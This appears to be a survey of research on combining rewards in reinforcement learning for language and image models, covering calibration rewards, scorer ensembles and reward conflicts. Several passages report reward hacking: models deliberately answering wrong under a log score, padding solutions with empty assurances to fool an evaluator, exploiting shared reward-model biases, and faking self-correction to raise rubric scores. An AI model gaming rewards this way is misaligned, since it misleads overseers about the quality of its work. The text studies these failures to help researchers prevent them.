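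Rubrics can include criteria that a program checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines these with judged criteria in one reward. Ordinary verifier training is then the special case in which a program checks every criterion. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, takes a weighted sum of a final-answer reward and a rubric score. A response that makes a listed error loses credit for both.

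The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. The study used verifiers for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, so the two rewards scored different prompts and could not rank the same group of responses differently.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a rubric is only as good as the judge that applies it. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can raise their rubric scores by visibly correcting and rechecking themselves without giving better answers.

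### Correctness and stated confidence

Some rewards are compatible by construction. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. A correct answer scores between 0 and 1 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model was 90% confident and −0.04 if it was 20% confident.

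Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct. The average reward is

$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term disappears when $q = p$, so the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so a more accurate answer always raises it. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.36 on average if the stated confidence is 60%, and 0.20 if it is 100%.

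Both terms are necessary. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can earn the maximum by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained on that score alone, accuracy fell to zero.

A logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but it can make accuracy unprofitable. The reward becomes $c + \ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The best confidence is still $q = p$, which gives an average of

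$$V(p) = p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Its derivative is

$$V'(p) = 1 + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is negative when $p$ is below $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. The best attainable reward therefore falls from 0 at $p = 0$ to −0.31 at $p = 0.27$, then climbs back to 0 at about $p = 0.65$. A model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

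A larger reward for correctness shrinks this range but can't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit. If a correct answer earns a reward of 5, failing deliberately still earns more reward on average when the chance of success is below about 2%. Damani and colleagues prove that any score that rewards honest confidence avoids this problem if, at every confidence level $q$, the penalty for a correct answer minus the penalty for a wrong one is at most the reward for being correct. With the Brier score, that difference is $1 - 2q$, which is never more than 1.

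They tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score.

### Accuracy and calibration in practice

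Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so 0 is perfect. The last two columns are averages over six other benchmarks.

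| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Other accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness + Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

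The Brier score greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy only slightly. On maths, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%. Two other models also lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on HotpotQA. Each loss is small enough to be chance, but accuracy fell in all four cases. The logarithmic score did slightly worse but didn't cause a collapse, perhaps because the model never learned to exploit it.

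In Damani and colleagues' results, training on correctness alone reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose towards the model's high stated confidence. They write that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, but their table shows this only on the other benchmarks.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy and calibration conflict whenever a model is overconfident. Their proof treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, although training on correctness also raises accuracy. Let $C$ be the average confidence, and let $\bar q_+$ and $\bar q_-$ be the averages for correct and wrong answers. If the confidence attached to each response stays the same, the covariance rule gives the initial change in the squared gap under training on correctness:

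$$\frac{d}{d\eta}(C-p)^2 = -2(C-p)\,p(1-p)\,\big[1 - (\bar q_+ - \bar q_-)\big]$$

For an overconfident model, this is never positive, so the gap doesn't grow. Ma and colleagues' results for stated confidence are consistent with this. Training Qwen3-8B on correctness alone raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 46.4% to 57.4% and lowered calibration error from 0.435 to 0.372. But overconfidence grew when they calculated confidence from the model's token probabilities, which training changes directly.

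They also found that the reward with the Brier score lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8%. Accuracy also fell on AIME 2025 but rose on the three easier benchmarks, and the overall average fell by only 0.9 points. The slope of $p^2$ may explain this pattern. Raising $p$ by one percentage point adds about 0.6 points to the best reward when $p$ is 30% and 1.8 when it is 90%, compared with 1 under correctness alone. Training may therefore give less weight to hard problems, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove much of this effect.

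Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a calibration reward only to the stated confidence. The confidence target combines the response's own correctness with the share of correct responses in its group, which is a steadier estimate of the model's chance of success. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the Brier reward.

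Damani and colleagues had tried a similar separation and found the opposite. Training only the confidence part gave the same HotpotQA accuracy as their joint reward but a higher calibration error, 0.08 instead of 0.03. They started from a model already trained on correctness, while DCPO trains both parts together, so the timing may matter more than the separation.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model can learn only from confidence values it tries. If it writes "95%" after every answer, it has no rollouts from which to learn that "40%" would have earned more. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) therefore proposes reading confidence from the model in a form that training can adjust directly, even if the model never writes a better number.

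## Image models trained on several scorers

Most scorers used to train image generators are learned models, except for tests of lettering and simple object arrangements. Methods that depend on a verifier, such as HERO, therefore have limited use here. Developers often combine several scorers. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), for example, uses an aesthetic scorer and one for text-image match. To find out which scorers reinforce each other, researchers mostly train on some of them and track how the scores from the others change.

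### Preference scorers tend to rise together

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, trained three image generators on one preference scorer, HPSv2.1, using reward backpropagation instead of GRPO. HPSv2.1 is a neural network, so its gradient shows how to change an image to raise the score. Reward backpropagation carries that gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. Backpropagating through every step would need too much memory and can make the gradient explode, so their methods backpropagate through only a few.

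They then scored pictures for 400 new prompts with HPSv2.1 and with scorers not used in training. PickScore and ImageReward also predict human preference, while UnifiedReward rates prompt match and image quality separately. The table shows the scores for one of their methods before and after training.

| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.2-Klein-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (trained on) | 0.288 → 0.400 | 0.302 → 0.413 | 0.287 → 0.432 |
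| PickScore | 22.50 → 23.50 | 22.59 → 23.78 | 22.32 → 23.69 |
| ImageReward | 0.95 → 1.45 | 1.01 → 1.49 | 1.14 → 1.64 |
| UnifiedReward, prompt match | 3.39 → 3.51 | 3.32 → 3.58 | 3.64 → 3.67 |
| UnifiedReward, image quality | 3.64 → 3.97 | 3.76 → 4.10 | 3.80 → 4.07 |

Wang and colleagues trained each generator with seven methods, and all four of the other scores rose in all 21 trained models. UnifiedReward's quality score rose more than its prompt-match score in every model, so the scorers' ratings seem to agree more on image quality than on how well the image matches the prompt.

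Learned scorers can also share biases, so their scores could all rise without the pictures getting better. GenEval is a more independent test because it uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. On FLUX.1-dev, the method in the table raised the GenEval score from 63.3% to 69.9%. About half of the gain came from prompts that give each object its own colour, where accuracy rose from 40.3% to 60.0%. Counting improved by only 1.6 points. Some of the other methods lowered accuracy on a few types of prompt, but never by more than a point.

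Other preference training has lowered GenEval scores. *MARBLE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each trained with Flow-GRPO on a single reward.

| Trained on | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 59% | 22.34 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| GenEval | 95% | 66% | 22.51 | 0.274 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
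| Text rendering | 66% | 92% | 22.41 | 0.280 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 54% | 68% | 23.50 | 0.316 | 5.90 | 1.29 |

Training on PickScore raised every other score in the table except GenEval, which fell by 9 points. Perhaps PickScore scores an attractive picture of three giraffes higher than a plain one of four, even when the prompt specified four. That doesn't explain why training on HPSv2.1, a similar scorer, raised GenEval in the other study. The two studies used different scorers, generators and training algorithms, and any of these differences could be the reason.

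The effects also aren't symmetric, since training on GenEval raised PickScore slightly, while training on PickScore lowered GenEval. Under the covariance rule, two rewards initially change each other at the same rate, but the rule assumes the same prompts and a small amount of training. These were full training runs for different tasks, so the asymmetry doesn't contradict the rule.

### A preference scorer and a prompt-matching scorer

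In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, on a prompt-matching score, and on the two combined. For the prompt-matching score, they asked a vision-language model (a language model that can also read images) whether the picture matched its caption. The score ran from 0 to 100 depending on how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No". The combined reward was PickScore plus a tenth of this score.

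They measured the results with two other tests, OneIG-Bench for prompt match and HPSv2 for human preference. Training on PickScore alone did little for prompt match, and training on the prompt-matching score alone did little for preference. With their training method, combining the two rewards gave the best results on both tests. It even beat training on the prompt-matching score alone on OneIG-Bench, although that benchmark closely tracks the prompt-matching score. The two rewards reinforced each other, probably because each constrains aspects of the image that the other doesn't. For example, rewarding a model only for including a sunflower doesn't train it to draw the sunflower well.

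McAllister and colleagues' training method makes two pictures from the same starting noise, with small random variations added during denoising. It then trains every denoising step to move in the direction from the worse picture to the better one, in proportion to the difference in reward. Flow-GRPO instead reinforces the random noise added at each step in generating a good picture, even though most of that noise was unrelated to the picture's quality.

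With the combined reward, the new method scored 82.1 for prompt match on OneIG-Bench after 200 epochs (rounds of generating and training) and 84.3 at its best. Flow-GRPO scored 71.1 and 79.6. When McAllister and colleagues changed only how Flow-GRPO added noise, its scores rose to 76.7 and 82.9, closing about half of the gap at 200 epochs and most of the gap between the best scores.

After about 500 epochs, Flow-GRPO's images began to show grid-like patterns and stripes, which were severe at epoch 830 and gone five epochs later. McAllister and colleagues attribute the patterns to noisy updates, which let any feature drift if the reward doesn't constrain it. They had also switched off the KL penalty, which would normally limit such drift. The combined reward seems to have penalized the patterns only weakly. A conflict between the two scorers can't be the whole explanation, because the new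 method used the same reward and never produced the patterns.

The new method also had problems when training went on too long. After about 200 epochs, colours became oversaturated and pictures for the same prompt became more alike, and PickScore itself eventually fell. All three rewards reduced variety, PickScore fastest and the prompt-matching score slowest. For the same gain in reward, the two training methods lost about the same amount of variety. Variety therefore also conflicts with these rewards, and neither scorer measures it.

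A developer can also ask a vision-language model about several qualities. McAllister and colleagues found it better to ask about each quality separately and add the scores. When they asked about several in one question, the easiest one to judge tended to dominate the answer, and training neglected the others.

### Keeping a subject's identity while following the prompt

Some image generators take a reference photo as well as a prompt. Given a photo of a particular cat and the prompt "a cat in a police outfit", the generator should draw that cat in that outfit. The easiest way to preserve the cat's identity is to copy the photo, which ignores the prompt.

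In *From Competition to Synergy*, Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained a generator called UNO on this task with 12 pictures per prompt. For the identity reward, they cut the subject out of its background and compared it with the reference using DINOv2, an image-recognition network. Their prompt reward was HPS-v3, a preference scorer that covers both prompt match and appearance. The table compares simple weightings of these rewards with their method, Customized-GRPO, which adds a synergy term and changes the weights from one denoising step to the next. The DINO and CLIP-I scores measure likeness to the reference, and CLIP-T measures prompt match.

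| Training | DINO | HPS-v3 | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 7.87 | 0.835 | 0.304 |
| Identity and prompt weighted 1:1 | 0.861 | 4.12 | 0.912 | 0.235 |
| Identity and prompt weighted 1:1.5 | 0.801 | 7.56 | 0.842 | 0.298 |
| Customized-GRPO | 0.812 | 8.32 | 0.862 | 0.301 |
| Without the synergy term | 0.795 | 7.95 | 0.838 | 0.295 |
| Without step weighting | 0.811 | 7.23 | 0.852 | 0.278 |

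With equal weights, identity improved greatly but prompt following collapsed. Weights of 1:1.5 prevented the collapse, but prompt following still did not improve, and the gain in the DINO score shrank by about 60%. Huang and colleagues describe this smaller gain as harm to identity, although the score was still above the untrained model's.

They attribute the failure to conflicts between rewards within each group of pictures. In 300 groups, 50.2% of the pictures had a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on the other. Two unrelated rewards would conflict about that often by chance, so identity and prompt following were probably nearly independent within those groups rather than opposed.

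Different reward scales can't explain the collapse either. Huang and colleagues normalised each reward separately before adding the advantages, much as GDPO does. With equal weights, neither reward can then correlate negatively with the merged advantage. If the model could adjust the probability of each picture separately, neither reward's average should have fallen. Shared parameters are a more likely cause, since copying the reference can spread to every prompt once the model has learned to do it. Giving every denoising step the same advantage may also matter.

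The synergy term increases the reward for pictures that do well on both aims and penalizes those that do well on only one. If $A_{\text{id}}$ and $A_{\text{prompt}}$ are the two advantages, the term is

$$S = \tanh(A_{\text{id}} \cdot A_{\text{prompt}})$$

The hyperbolic tangent keeps $S$ between −1 and 1. If $B$ is the ordinary weighted sum of the two advantages and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the synergy term, the merged advantage is

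$$A = \begin{cases} B + \alpha S & \text{if either advantage is positive} \\ B - \alpha S & \text{if neither is} \end{cases}$$

The sign changes in the second line because the product of two negative advantages is positive, and without the change it would reduce the penalty for an image that fails on both. The results below use 0.5 for both weights and for $\alpha$.

| Identity advantage | Prompt advantage | Weighted sum | With the synergy term |
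|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1.00 | +1.38 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.38 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.38 |

GD2PO would drop the picture in the middle row, while this rule trains against it. A picture that is excellent on one aim and only slightly poor on the other can still have a positive merged advantage. For example, advantages of +2 and −0.5 merge to +0.37.

The rule can also penalize a picture that badly misses the prompt more heavily when it resembles the subject slightly better. For example, a picture with a prompt advantage of −2 and average identity has a merged advantage of −1.00. If its identity is somewhat better than average, at +0.5, the merged advantage drops to −1.13.

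Huang and colleagues found that $\alpha$ has to be moderate. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 improved both scores, but at 1.0 the DINO score rose to 0.858 and HPS-v3 fell to 6.73. Setting the synergy term to the larger of the two advantages raised DINO to 0.884 but lowered HPS-v3 to 6.26, presumably because a picture then needs to succeed on only one aim to score well. Using the smaller advantage gave a DINO score of 0.785 and an HPS-v3 score of 7.81, little better than no training.

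### Matching rewards to denoising steps

Huang and colleagues separated half-finished pictures into broad shapes and fine detail, and found that the shapes settled early while detail built up throughout generation. Whether a cat wears a police outfit depends largely on the early steps, while the exact markings of its fur depend more on the late ones.

Customized-GRPO therefore gives the prompt reward a weight of 0.7 in roughly the first six of 25 steps. The weight then falls smoothly to 0.3 for the last few steps, and the identity reward gets the rest. With the synergy term included, a picture that succeeds on only one aim now has an advantage that varies by step.

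| Picture | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right subject, wrong scene (+1 and −1) | −0.78 | +0.02 |
| Wrong subject, right scene (−1 and +1) | +0.02 | −0.78 |

Training therefore discourages the stage that probably caused the failure and barely changes the other. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation*, Pavlenko and colleagues similarly applied each reward for a language model only to its own block of text. In an image generator, no step is tied to a single reward, so the weights can only shift emphasis between rewards.

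When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule, giving identity more weight early and the prompt more weight late, DINO fell to 0.613 and HPS-v3 to 5.58, both far below the untrained model's scores. A more extreme version of the original order, with all the weight on the prompt at the start and all of it on identity at the end, also did worse. It lowered HPS-v3 to 6.39, so late steps can still undo much of the prompt's earlier effect on the image.

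Step weighting and the synergy term each prevented most of the collapse on their own. Step weighting alone gave an HPS-v3 score of 7.95, and the synergy term with fixed equal weights gave 7.23, compared with 4.12 for equal weights alone. Only the full method clearly improved on the untrained model in both identity and HPS-v3.

It is less clear that the training improved prompt following itself. HPS-v3 was one of the training rewards, so it is not an independent measure, and CLIP-T, which was not a reward, fell slightly from 0.304 to 0.301. Eight annotators compared 200 pairs of pictures from the trained and untrained models. They preferred the trained model for identity in 54% of cases and the untrained model in 21%. For prompt following, they preferred the trained model in 50% of cases and the untrained model in 22%, but that question also covered visual quality.

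The choice of scorers also affected the conflict. When Huang and colleagues applied the same method with CLIP-I as the identity reward and CLIP-T as the prompt reward, CLIP-T fell from 0.304 to 0.213, even though the model was trained to raise it, and HPS-v3 fell to 5.24. CLIP-I compares whole pictures, so it may reward copying the reference's background, which the prompt usually asks the model to change. CLIP-I and CLIP-T had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.48 and 0.51, compared with 0.75 and 0.76 for the scorers Huang and colleagues preferred. Some of the conflict between identity and prompt may therefore come from poor scorers.

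Huang and colleagues set their schedule by hand, but a developer could measure when each score is decided. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes DenseGRPO, which predicts the finished picture at every step and credits the step with the resulting change in score. Like the potential-based rewards for reasoning steps, these changes add up to a total that depends only on the first and last predictions. With a single reward, DenseGRPO reached a PickScore of 23.1, compared with 22.5 for Flow-GRPO. Computing the changes separately for several scorers would show which steps affect each score.

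### Lettering, colour and picture quality

Training on one narrow reward can damage qualities it doesn't measure. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-GRPO*, trained a model only to render text accurately, and its PickScore fell quickly. The text-rendering model in Zhao and colleagues' comparison kept its PickScore, so the damage isn't inevitable. The two models may have differed in how long they trained or in the strength of their KL penalty.

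Lyu and colleagues then built a test with three rewards. They took prompts that ask for written text and gave the text one of ten colours, which produced 17,641 training prompts and 914 test prompts. The first reward measured the accuracy of the lettering, the second was a vision-language model's judgement of whether the text had the right colour, and the third was PickScore divided by 26.

That division leaves PickScore with little influence in a weighted sum. A one-point gain in PickScore, which is a large improvement, adds only 0.04 to the reward, while lettering can range from 0 to 1. Suppose the lettering and colour rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.2 within a group and the PickScore reward has one of 0.02. If the three are uncorrelated, lettering and colour each correlate with the total at 0.71, and PickScore at only 0.07.

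Multi-GRPO normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, which raises all three correlations to 0.58. It then averages the advantages.

Multi-GRPO also samples pictures in a branching tree instead of independently. It starts eight paths from the same noise, splits each into three at the second denoising step, and splits each of those into two at the fourth, producing 48 pictures. It scores each early state by the average reward of all the pictures that came from it, which estimates an early decision's value more reliably than the reward of one picture. Splitting later would be less useful because the resulting pictures look nearly identical.

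The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Flow-GRPO trained on the sum of the three rewards with equal weights.

| Training | Colour | Lettering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO, advantages added instead of averaged | 0.984 | 0.955 | 23.78 |

PickScore rose by 0.35 with the plain sum and by 1.07 with Multi-GRPO, which also kept nearly all of the improvement in colour and lettering. Lyu and colleagues tested Multi-GRPO's parts in turn and found that branching helped all three rewards somewhat, while separate normalisation produced most of the additional gain in PickScore.

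They suggest that a mild conflict among the rewards may have caused the small loss in lettering. In the last row, all three scores were higher when the advantages were added instead of averaged, so the conflict is unlikely to be a real limit. The main method's policy was therefore not on the Pareto front.

Adding instead of averaging makes every advantage three times as large. Lyu and colleagues think this helps when the rewards agree, because it strengthens the signal. Their training objective also includes a KL penalty, so tripling the advantages has about the same effect as cutting that penalty to a third. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model move further from its starting point.

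### From Pareto selection to adjusted weights

In *Parrot*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2024) made early use of the Pareto front in training image generators. They argued that hand-set weights are hard to tune and can push some scores too far at the expense of others. Parrot uses four kinds of scorer, for aesthetics, human preference, text-image match and image sentiment. Within each batch, it selects the pictures that no other picture dominates. For example, if three pictures score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) on two rewards, it drops only the third, because the second beats it on both.

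Lee and colleagues also trained a second network that expands a short prompt into a more detailed one. A user can change the balance between rewards without retraining by adding words to the prompt that favour a particular reward. The generator is also guided by the original prompt, to keep the expanded one from changing the subject.

Pareto selection becomes less selective as the number of scorers grows. With eight pictures and two unrelated scorers, an average of about 2.7 pictures are undominated. With four unrelated scorers, the average is 5.8, so the rule keeps most of the batch. The rule also does not favor a balanced picture over one that is best on a single reward and terrible on the rest.

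Several methods followed Parrot, but no single one replaced it. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes two successors from 2025 that learn from pairs of better and worse pictures. CaPO first puts the scorers' outputs on comparable scales, while BalancedPO combines them by majority vote. The paper's own method moves whole batches of pictures towards the Pareto front. Like Parrot, *POCA* (2026) sorts pictures by dominance, but it focuses on rendering text and adds a curriculum that selects the training prompts. Methods based on GRPO, such as Multi-GRPO, mostly keep every picture and adjust how much each reward counts.

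Zhao and colleagues' method, MARBLE, adjusts the reward weights automatically. They trained on PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP's text-image match, text rendering and GenEval together. Many pictures are informative about only some of these rewards. For instance, a picture of a cat doesn't show how well the model writes text. When they used an ordinary weighted sum, the update opposed at least one reward's gradient in 80% of the batches they measured.

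MARBLE computes a gradient for each reward and scales each to length 1, giving $\hat g_1, \dots, \hat g_K$. It then chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} \Big\| \sum_k \alpha_k\, \hat g_k \Big\|^2$$

The shortest combination gives extra weight to gradients that point against the others. Suppose three preference scorers have identical gradients, and the text-rendering gradient has a cosine of −0.5 with them. With equal weights, the combined gradient has an inner product of 0.625 with each preference gradient and −0.125 with the text gradient, so text rendering gets worse. MARBLE gives text rendering half of the total weight, which makes both inner products 0.25, so all four rewards rise.

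Computing five gradients at every step nearly halves the training speed. MARBLE therefore updates the reward weights only every tenth step and smooths them over time. On the other steps, it uses the smoothed weights to combine the separately normalised advantages. This requires only one gradient, so training runs at 97% of the speed of training on a weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues compared this method with simpler rules.

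| Rule | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | CLIP match | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | 92% | 91% | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| Separate advantages, equal weights | 86% | 89% | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 |
| New weights at every step | 92% | 92% | 21.32 | 0.267 | 0.301 |
| MARBLE | 93% | 96% | 22.62 | 0.283 | 0.355 |

Normalising the advantages separately accounts for the whole gain in PickScore and most of the gain in HPSv2.1, but it lowers the scores for GenEval and text rendering. The adjusted weights restore both scores and improve text rendering further, but only when the weights change slowly. When Zhao and colleagues recomputed them at every step, the results were about the same as the weighted sum's, probably because weights estimated from a single batch fluctuate too much.

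## When the rewards agree and are wrong together

Two rewards can rise together throughout training while the model barely improves, or even gets worse, at what the developer wanted. Correlations, conflict ratios and gradient cosines only compare rewards with one another, so a mistake that two scorers share shows up as agreement.

### A bias that every scorer shares

Suppose several scorers rate the same responses, and scorer $j$ gives each response the score

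$$s_j = q + b + e_j$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality, $b$ is a bias that all the scorers share, such as extra credit for long answers, and $e_j$ is scorer $j$'s own noise. All three vary independently from response to response, each with a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 3, and any two scores have a covariance of 2, so their correlation is 2/3. By the covariance rule, training on either score would strongly raise the other, even though half of their covariance comes from the shared bias.

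Averaging $J$ scorers reduces the variance of the noise to $1/J$ but leaves $q$ and $b$ as they were. Under a small amount of training on the average, the score rises in proportion to its own variance, which is $2 + 1/J$. True quality rises in proportion to its covariance with the score, which is 1. The share of the gain that is true quality is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2 + 1/J}$$

This is about 33% with one scorer and about 45% with five, and it never exceeds 50%. Adding similar scorers reduces noise but not shared bias.

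The share of a gain in score that is true quality can also shrink as the model improves. Once most responses are good, quality varies less from one response to the next. If its variance falls to 0.1 while the variance of the bias stays at 1, true quality makes up at most 0.1/1.1, or 9%, of any further gain.

So far, quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality can fall if a rare response exploits the scorers' shared bias. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a quality 2 below average, but every scorer overrates it by 10. The table shows the result of applying the exponential tilt to the average of enough scorers that their individual noise cancels out. It assumes that quality and bias follow bell curves among the other responses.

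| Strength of training, $\eta$ | Responses with the exploit | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 1.29 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 52.3% | 5.14 | −0.57 |

Between the last two rows, the score quadruples while quality drops below its starting point. If only one of the many scorers overrated the exploit, the exploit's average score would be about −2, and training would make it rarer. An ensemble therefore protects well against errors that its members don't share.

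Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared bias of this kind, because swapping $q$ and $b$ in the formula turns quality into bias without changing any score. Disagreement among the scorers doesn't reveal it either, because it comes only from their own noise. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for policies that follow the exponential tilt. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average approaches the one that the scorers' common tendency would produce, including any bias in it.

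### What reward-model ensembles can and can't fix

The main early test of this was *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). The researchers pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times to get 25 reward models per task. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. They disagreed much more about the responses of a policy trained with one of them as its reward, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

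Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models at picking the best of several candidate summaries. The chosen summary beat the original policy's in 90% of cases when the five models came from different pretraining runs and in 87.3% when they shared a pretraining run. Single models averaged 85.3%.

But some exploits worked on the whole ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. In the human preference data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers did, so the raters had shown no preference for lists. Three of the five ensemble members produced the same habit when used alone, and so did the average of all five. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Training for factual consistency made them shorter and caused the policy to leave out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less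 that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy towards responses unlike any in the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training the reward models with different random seeds doesn't prevent this if they all use the same data.

Later studies estimated how many independent scorers an ensemble is worth. If the errors of $J$ equally reliable scorers have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

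$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

scorers with independent errors. In the model above, the error is $b + e_j$ and $\rho$ is 0.5, so four scorers are worth 1.6 and an unlimited number are worth only 2.

Real judges come close to these figures. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine language-model judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

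Both estimates may exaggerate the shared error. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like a mistake shared by all the judges being tested. They tried two reference judges from different model families, and the two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Kohli compared the nine judges with reference labels, but a wrong label would also look like a unanimous error.

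In a separate test with exact answers, Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school maths problems. Averaging their scores instead of using one judge raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points, although it clearly reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen solution. With averaging, the chosen solution was correct for 10% of the problems, while at least one of the 32 was correct for about 37%. None of five alternatives to the plain average, including taking the lowest score and weighting judges by how their errors correlate, did clearly better. The model that wrote the solutions got only 3% right, which made choosing a correct one unusually hard.

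### Training on several judges at once

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble in full training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K without giving it the answers. They asked an evaluator model whether each solution's answer was correct and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with a verifier.

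When training continued well past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled up with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The timing fits the shared-bias model, because once nearly all the answers were right, little variation in quality remained for the reward to measure.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Two of the four, the model itself and SmolLM3, had already led to falling accuracy when used alone, so the ensemble could have been stronger. Still, the result shows that evaluators from different developers can share a weakness.

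Showing the evaluator the right answer on 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10%. So few may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". If an empty assurance raises that probability from 90% to 99% when the evaluator can't see the right answer, the reward rises by 0.095. If the evaluator can see that the model's answer is wrong and the probability drops from 90% to 0.1%, the reward falls by 6.8, which cancels the gain on about 70 other prompts.

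Image scorers can share weaknesses even when they work quite differently. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on the preference scorer HPS, on an object detector, and on both together. Each reward alone improved its own kind of score and lowered others. The combination gave steadier, more moderate gains, but its pictures, like those produced under every other reward tested, were still oversaturated and contained malformed objects.

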